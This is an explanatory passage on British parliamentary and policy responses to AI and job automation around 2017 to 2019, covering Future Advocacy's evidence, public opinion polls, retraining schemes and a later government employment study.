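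The committee also reprinted one of Future Advocacy's polls. YouGov had surveyed 2,108 adults for it in autumn 2017, and AI for Good gives the main results: 7% were worried about automation of their own jobs and 28% about jobs in their area. Buston told the peers that the public seemed less worried, or less aware, than it might be. But the level of concern a poll finds depends on the question. When the think tank Demos asked people that October whether AI and automation posed a risk to their current jobs, 35% said yes. YouGov had asked about the near future, and people can see a risk without worrying about it.

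On retraining, Future Advocacy had told the committee about Accenture, which reportedly automated 17,000 jobs without anyone becoming unemployed. The claim came from an Accenture executive, and a large consulting firm can move staff to new work much more easily than a call centre can. Susskind doubted that redundant lorry drivers could often retrain as software engineers. Future Advocacy seems to have shared some of this concern, since it also warned the peers that planned trials of semi-automated lorry convoys could threaten the haulage and logistics industry, which had 2.2 million employees.

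The committee called for continuous analysis of how AI was developing in Britain, and for policies to respond to it. It also backed the National Retraining Scheme, which the government had announced in November 2017 with an initial £64 million, and asked industry to match the public money. This was close to what Buston wanted, but the committee's recommendations on jobs did not include his regional strategies. Many other witnesses had also asked for retraining, so he can't take much credit for it.

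There is no known mention of Future Advocacy in the government's response to the Lords or in the debate on 17 January 2018 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber.

A written question from December 2017 comes closer to Buston's request for regional research. Parallel Parliament's *Automation* (2017) records that an MP asked the business secretary to commission a formal assessment of how automation could affect regional economies over the next ten years. The minister Claire Perry began her answer with the opportunities of AI, the review of the industry and the government's Industrial Strategy. The constituency study had come out less than two months earlier and may have prompted the question, but the MP did not refer to Future Advocacy.

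The government did later publish research along these lines, in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on UK Employment*. At a workshop in July 2019, experts judged how easily machines could take over a range of occupations within 5, 10 and 20 years. The researchers extended those judgements to other jobs, much as Frey and Osborne had done, and used official statistics to produce a more detailed breakdown. The experts made their judgements before software could write fluent prose or working code on request, so the estimates were probably of little use to ministers by 2025, when an MP asked for a forecast of job losses.
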